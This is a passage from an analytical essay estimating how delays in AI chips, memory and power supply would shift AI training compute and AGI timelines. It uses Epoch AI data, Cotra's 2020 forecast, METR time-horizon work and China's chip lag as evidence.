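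Statements from named executives are somewhat stronger evidence than those from anonymous sources. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, according to the Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both statements were predictions, though, and The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that companies building applications on existing models had so far noticed almost no effect.

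## How much does a hardware delay move AI timelines?

A two-year delay in AI processors would probably set back the training compute of leading models by only about half a year, because developers also use more chips each year and train their models for longer. The setback could approach the full two years if shortages of memory or electricity kept developers from adding chips. A lasting slowdown in chip progress would matter much more than a one-time delay, since its effect grows with time.

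### Better chips, more chips and longer training

Training compute is roughly the product of three quantities:

training compute = performance per chip × number of chips × length of training

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measured how fast each had grown in leading models since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The shares come from the same analysis, as quoted in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

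| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | – |

The three separate rates multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI lacked some of the figures for many models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement.

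Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, presumably because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. It expects leading models to reach this limit around 2027. Developers may already be compensating for the limit by building larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. By comparison, better chips and more chips together accounted for about 2.4-fold annual growth in training compute after 2018.

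How fast chips improve depends on what you measure. The first rate in the table below is the one given above. The second and fourth come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the third from Epoch AI's data on arithmetic speed, the fifth from its data on chip sales, and the last from its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
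| Performance of chips used for leading models | since 2018 | 41% |
| Raw AI performance per chip | since 2015 | 60% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | since 2016 | 36% |
| Performance per dollar | since the early 2010s | 32% |
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | up to 2023 | 19% |

### How much of a chip's progress is density?

The old roadmaps forecast transistor density, but most of the recent gain in AI processors came from other sources. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, performs about 11 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which were then the usual format for training. The H100, released in 2022, performs 90 times as many on 16-bit numbers.

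The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so it is four times as dense as the P100 and a third larger. Without its specialised circuits, it is only about six times as fast on 32-bit numbers, roughly in line with the increase in transistors. The remaining 15-fold speedup comes from using shorter numbers and from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

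| Source of the gain, P100 to H100 | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 4.0 | 31% |
| Larger chip | 1.3 | 6% |
| Clock frequency and other changes | 1.1 | 3% |
| Number format and tensor cores | 15 | 60% |

This split probably understates what better manufacturing contributed. Tensor cores are built from transistors, and finer processes reduce the energy each operation uses. Without that reduction, the H100 couldn't run so many circuits at once within its power limit.

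Nvidia's next gain in speed depended even less on transistor density. The B200 of 2024 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but it joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece is only about 1.1 times as fast as an H100, so most of the gain came from adding the second piece.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. At the rates in Epoch AI's 2023 report, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years, while memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than sixfold. But faster memory and better links between chips can greatly increase a system's useful output. Epoch AI's list of findings reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

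Transistor density may matter more in future, because designers have nearly exhausted the gains from using fewer bits per number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose new chips arrive D years late but developers buy as many as planned and train for as long as planned. If chip performance grows by a factor h each year and training compute by a factor g, then

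delay in training compute = D × ln(h) / ln(g)

With Epoch AI's rates, a two-year delay halves the performance per chip (1.41² ≈ 2), and

2 × ln(1.41) / ln(4.17) ≈ 0.48 years

or just under six months. If training compute grew fivefold a year, at the top of the four- to fivefold range that Epoch AI had found earlier, the delay would be about five months.

| Case | Chip growth (h) | Compute growth (g) | Cost of a two-year delay |
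|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central rates | 1.41 | 4.17 | 5.8 months |
| Chips normally improve 60% a year | 1.60 | 4.17 | 7.9 months |
| Only density is late | 1.24 | 4.17 | 3.6 months |
| Training runs have stopped getting longer | 1.41 | 2.73 | 8.2 months |
| Number of chips and length of training are fixed | 1.41 | 1.41 | 24 months |

The third row is based on the growth in density from the P100 to the H100 and on the assumption that designers keep improving everything else on schedule. It is the closest match to a roadmap date slipping by two years. The last two rows show that the same delay moves AI timelines more when other sources of growth run out.

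Developers could avoid the delay entirely by buying twice as many of the older chips. At the usual rate of growth in chip numbers, they would need those chips, and the money and electricity to run them, about 1.3 years ahead of schedule. A late chip would also affect only part of a developer's stock at first, because developers keep using older chips for years. Epoch AI found that the last leading model trained on a given chip typically comes out 3.9 years after the chip's release.

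Averages can hide the effect of a single product. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year, and then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If Blackwell had been a year late and budgets had stayed the same, the setback in 2025 could have been

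ln(1.91) / ln(4.17) ≈ 0.45 years

or more than five months from a delay of only one year. Blackwell's actual delay of about three months may have cost a little over a month.

### A late generation or slower progress

After a one-off delay, training compute grows at its old pace from a lower level, and the gap in time stays the same. If the growth rate itself falls from g to g′, a level that was T years away is now further off by

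delay = T × (ln(g) / ln(g′) − 1)

The table applies both formulas to levels that the old trend would reach in three, five or ten years. Delays are in years.

| Change | Due in 3 years | Due in 5 years | Due in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips two years late, then the old pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chips improve half as fast (19% a year) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Chips stop improving | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
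| Training runs stop getting longer | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Chips improve half as fast and runs stop getting longer | 2.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Halving the pace of chip progress sets hardware back less than a two-year delay does at first, but more after about three and a half years. For a forecast that reaches into the 2030s, whether a roadmap's pace will hold is therefore more important than whether a single node is late. A late node matters mainly as possible evidence that the pace has changed, and that evidence is ambiguous because the delay may be limited to one company. Intel's 10 nm process, for example, was four years late, while TSMC kept to its own dates.

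### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of AI progress based on how much computing power developers can afford. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how many operations it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then projected spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress (improvements that let developers get the same result with less computing) to estimate the year someone could afford the training run. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

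An early critic, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, thought her hardware forecast too optimistic. It had the price of computing halving about every two and a half years, which implies a fourfold gain in performance per dollar in five years. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, offers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the A100, released in 2020. Scored like a roadmap date, the forecast was slightly too early:

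delay = ln(4/3.6) / ln(1.32) ≈ 0.4 years

Epoch AI adjusts the A100's price for inflation only from 2023. Adjusting from 2020 would increase the gain and could turn this small delay into a small lead. Either way, the price forecast was off by only a few months after five years, which is better than most of the roadmap forecasts and extrapolations over similar periods.

Cotra's forecast underestimated software progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and said she spent the least time on this part. Because algorithms improved faster than expected and training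 runs grew longer, which neither forecast included, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance that Cotra's forecast had to cover at about twelve factors of ten. At a constant rate, that takes

ln(10¹²) / ln(3.6) ≈ 22 years or ln(10¹²) / ln(10.7) ≈ 12 years

With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The wrong growth rate accounts for ten years of the difference, and roughly three-quarters of those ten years comes from algorithms. A two-year delay in the fall of computing prices would have moved the date by only about five months at the slower growth rate and three months at the faster one.

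Hardware would have mattered more if Cotra had been right about algorithms. A forecast for 2053 relies on 33 years of falling prices, or about 13 halvings, and no roadmap extends that far. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her model mostly amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that the assumption hardly matters because AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, but that reply depends on the shorter timeline being right.

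### Models based on the length of tasks

More recent forecasts use measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses OpenAI's o1 model to show why the growth rate matters so much. o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one working month. At one doubling every 218 days, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. A setback that cut the horizon in half once would add one doubling, or about seven months, whereas a slowdown that made every later doubling take twice as long would add 4.8 years.

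AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends this trend, but relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The model includes computing power for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and the speedup from AI systems that do part of the research. It simulates many combinations of assumptions, some based on data and others that the forecasters call intuitive guesses.

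With median assumptions, the forecasters' date for a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, moved from January 2027 in their previous model to December 2031. About one year of the five-year shift is due to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and another to the limit that computing power places on experiments. About two years are due to a smaller speedup from automated research, and the last to updates to other assumptions, mostly about the time-horizon trend.

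The shape of the trend in time horizons matters more than the hardware projection. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that replacing accelerating growth with constant growth delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, changes the date to 2030.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the effect of computing power directly. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the efficiency of algorithms A, and A improves with the computing power E that researchers use for experiments:

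Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment of some months, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, this gives

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of total computing power for research

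where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, because fewer experiments also slow down algorithmic progress.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, though part of the flattening disappeared when they adjusted for how efficiently each model's compute was split between size and data.

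Under OpenAI's own spending projections, computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the path to them falls in the slow period.

The estimates can change a lot with the assumptions. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra computing power decline, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving the growth of computing power then reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50.

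The model also excludes a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more computing power, so it would exaggerate the delay if such a loop started. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth. Kokotajlo's favoured explanation is that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. If he is right, time horizons can grow faster for a while without a matching rise in total computing power.

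Their estimates can also be used to calculate the effect of a one-off delay. If only training compute is halved, the time horizon falls by 27 percent, which takes about three months to regain at one doubling every seven months. If compute for experiments is halved too, recovery takes about six months, close to the result of the simple calculation.

### Algorithms and budgets

If algorithms keep improving at their usual pace while chips are late, those improvements make up part of the loss. The formula for the delay then uses the growth of effective compute in place of g. These figures are for chips that arrive two years late and training compute that normally grows 4.17-fold.

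| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's 2020 forecast) | 5.4× | 4.9 months |
| 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 12.5× | 3.3 months |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 14.6× | 3.1 months |

The true rate is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' 95 percent range runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, which gives a delay of about four months at the slowest rate and less than two months at the fastest. Astral Codex Ten notes that the apparent rate can differ by a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

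Algorithms also might well not keep improving at their usual pace, because researchers need chips to train the models that test new ideas. Three months seems a reasonable estimate of the delay to AI timelines if human insight limits research, and six months if experiments do.

AI companies can also compensate for a hardware delay by spending more. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending rather than better hardware. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, so they could outbid other users for a larger share. Raising their share from 25 to 50 percent would make up for a halving of performance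 per chip.

They can do that only once or twice before they run out of other users to outbid. Spending also can't keep growing three- or fourfold a year for long. At the current rate, Anthropic would be spending ten times as much in less than two years, or close to $400 billion a year. Once budgets level off, better chips become the main source of growth in computing power, so a hardware delay has a larger effect.

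### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

AI systems need processors, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and electricity, and whichever is scarcest sets the number of systems:

working systems = min(processors, memory, packaging, power)

If memory is the scarcest part, a delayed process node doesn't reduce the number of systems that can be built, but a delayed memory factory does. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips. An executive at the memory maker Micron said that December that the gap between supply and demand was the widest he had seen in his 25 years in the industry.

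Electricity can also limit how much computing a developer adds. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed about the same, so spending more on chips requires proportionally more power. A developer that can't get more power can add computing only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of four years earlier, a gain of 32 percent a year. For such a developer, a two-year delay in chips would set back growth in computing by the full two years, as it would if the number of chips were fixed.

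Evidence from 2026 suggests that the supply of AI computing capacity is tight but can still grow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI processors, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters, so suppliers could still expand quickly.

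Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that chips, power, data and investment can all keep growing at their current rates until 2030, and that changes such as a loss of investor confidence are a more credible reason for a slowdown. This argument is about feasibility, so it doesn't rule out a shortage of a year or two, which is long enough for a late chip to delay AI progress much more than the average rates suggest.

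### Does a national delay become an equal delay in AI?

China's record is strong evidence that a hardware delay does not delay AI by the same amount. Its chipmakers are about five years or more behind TSMC, but estimates of the American lead in AI models are all under seven months.

| Measure | China's approximate lag |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking, 7 nm | 5 years |
| Chipmaking, 5 nm | more than 6½ years |
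| Total AI computing power | 2 years |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 2¼ years |
| AI models | 3 to 6½ months |

These are lags behind the leader, including the part that existed before export controls. The two computing figures are conversions of findings in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting chips that China makes itself. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, a ratio of 7.2 corresponds to

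ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If capacity doubles every seven months, that gap equals a little over two years of growth.

Chinese companies reduced the first gap, between chipmaking and computing power, by importing, renting and smuggling chips. Algorithmic progress helps explain the second. If effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year and Chinese developers have equally good algorithms, having 7.2 times less computing power puts them

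ln(7.2) / ln(12.5) ≈ 0.8 years

behind, or about nine months. With the American advantage of 16 to one in training that the Institute for Progress estimated, it would be 13 months. The institute's own estimate of the American lead without distillation was also 13 months. The match may be luck, because national totals don't show how much computing power went into any one model.

Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A country with no advanced chip factories can therefore use models less than a year behind the best ones without training its own. It still needs chips to run them, so a chip shortage would limit how many people could use the models more than it would delay when they first got access.

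However, the short lag of Chinese models doesn't show what would happen if China had to rely on its own chips, because many of these models were trained on Nvidia's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips, and he expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. The November 2026 rule now restricts rented chips as well, so Chinese developers have fewer ways to keep chipmaking delays from slowing their AI progress.
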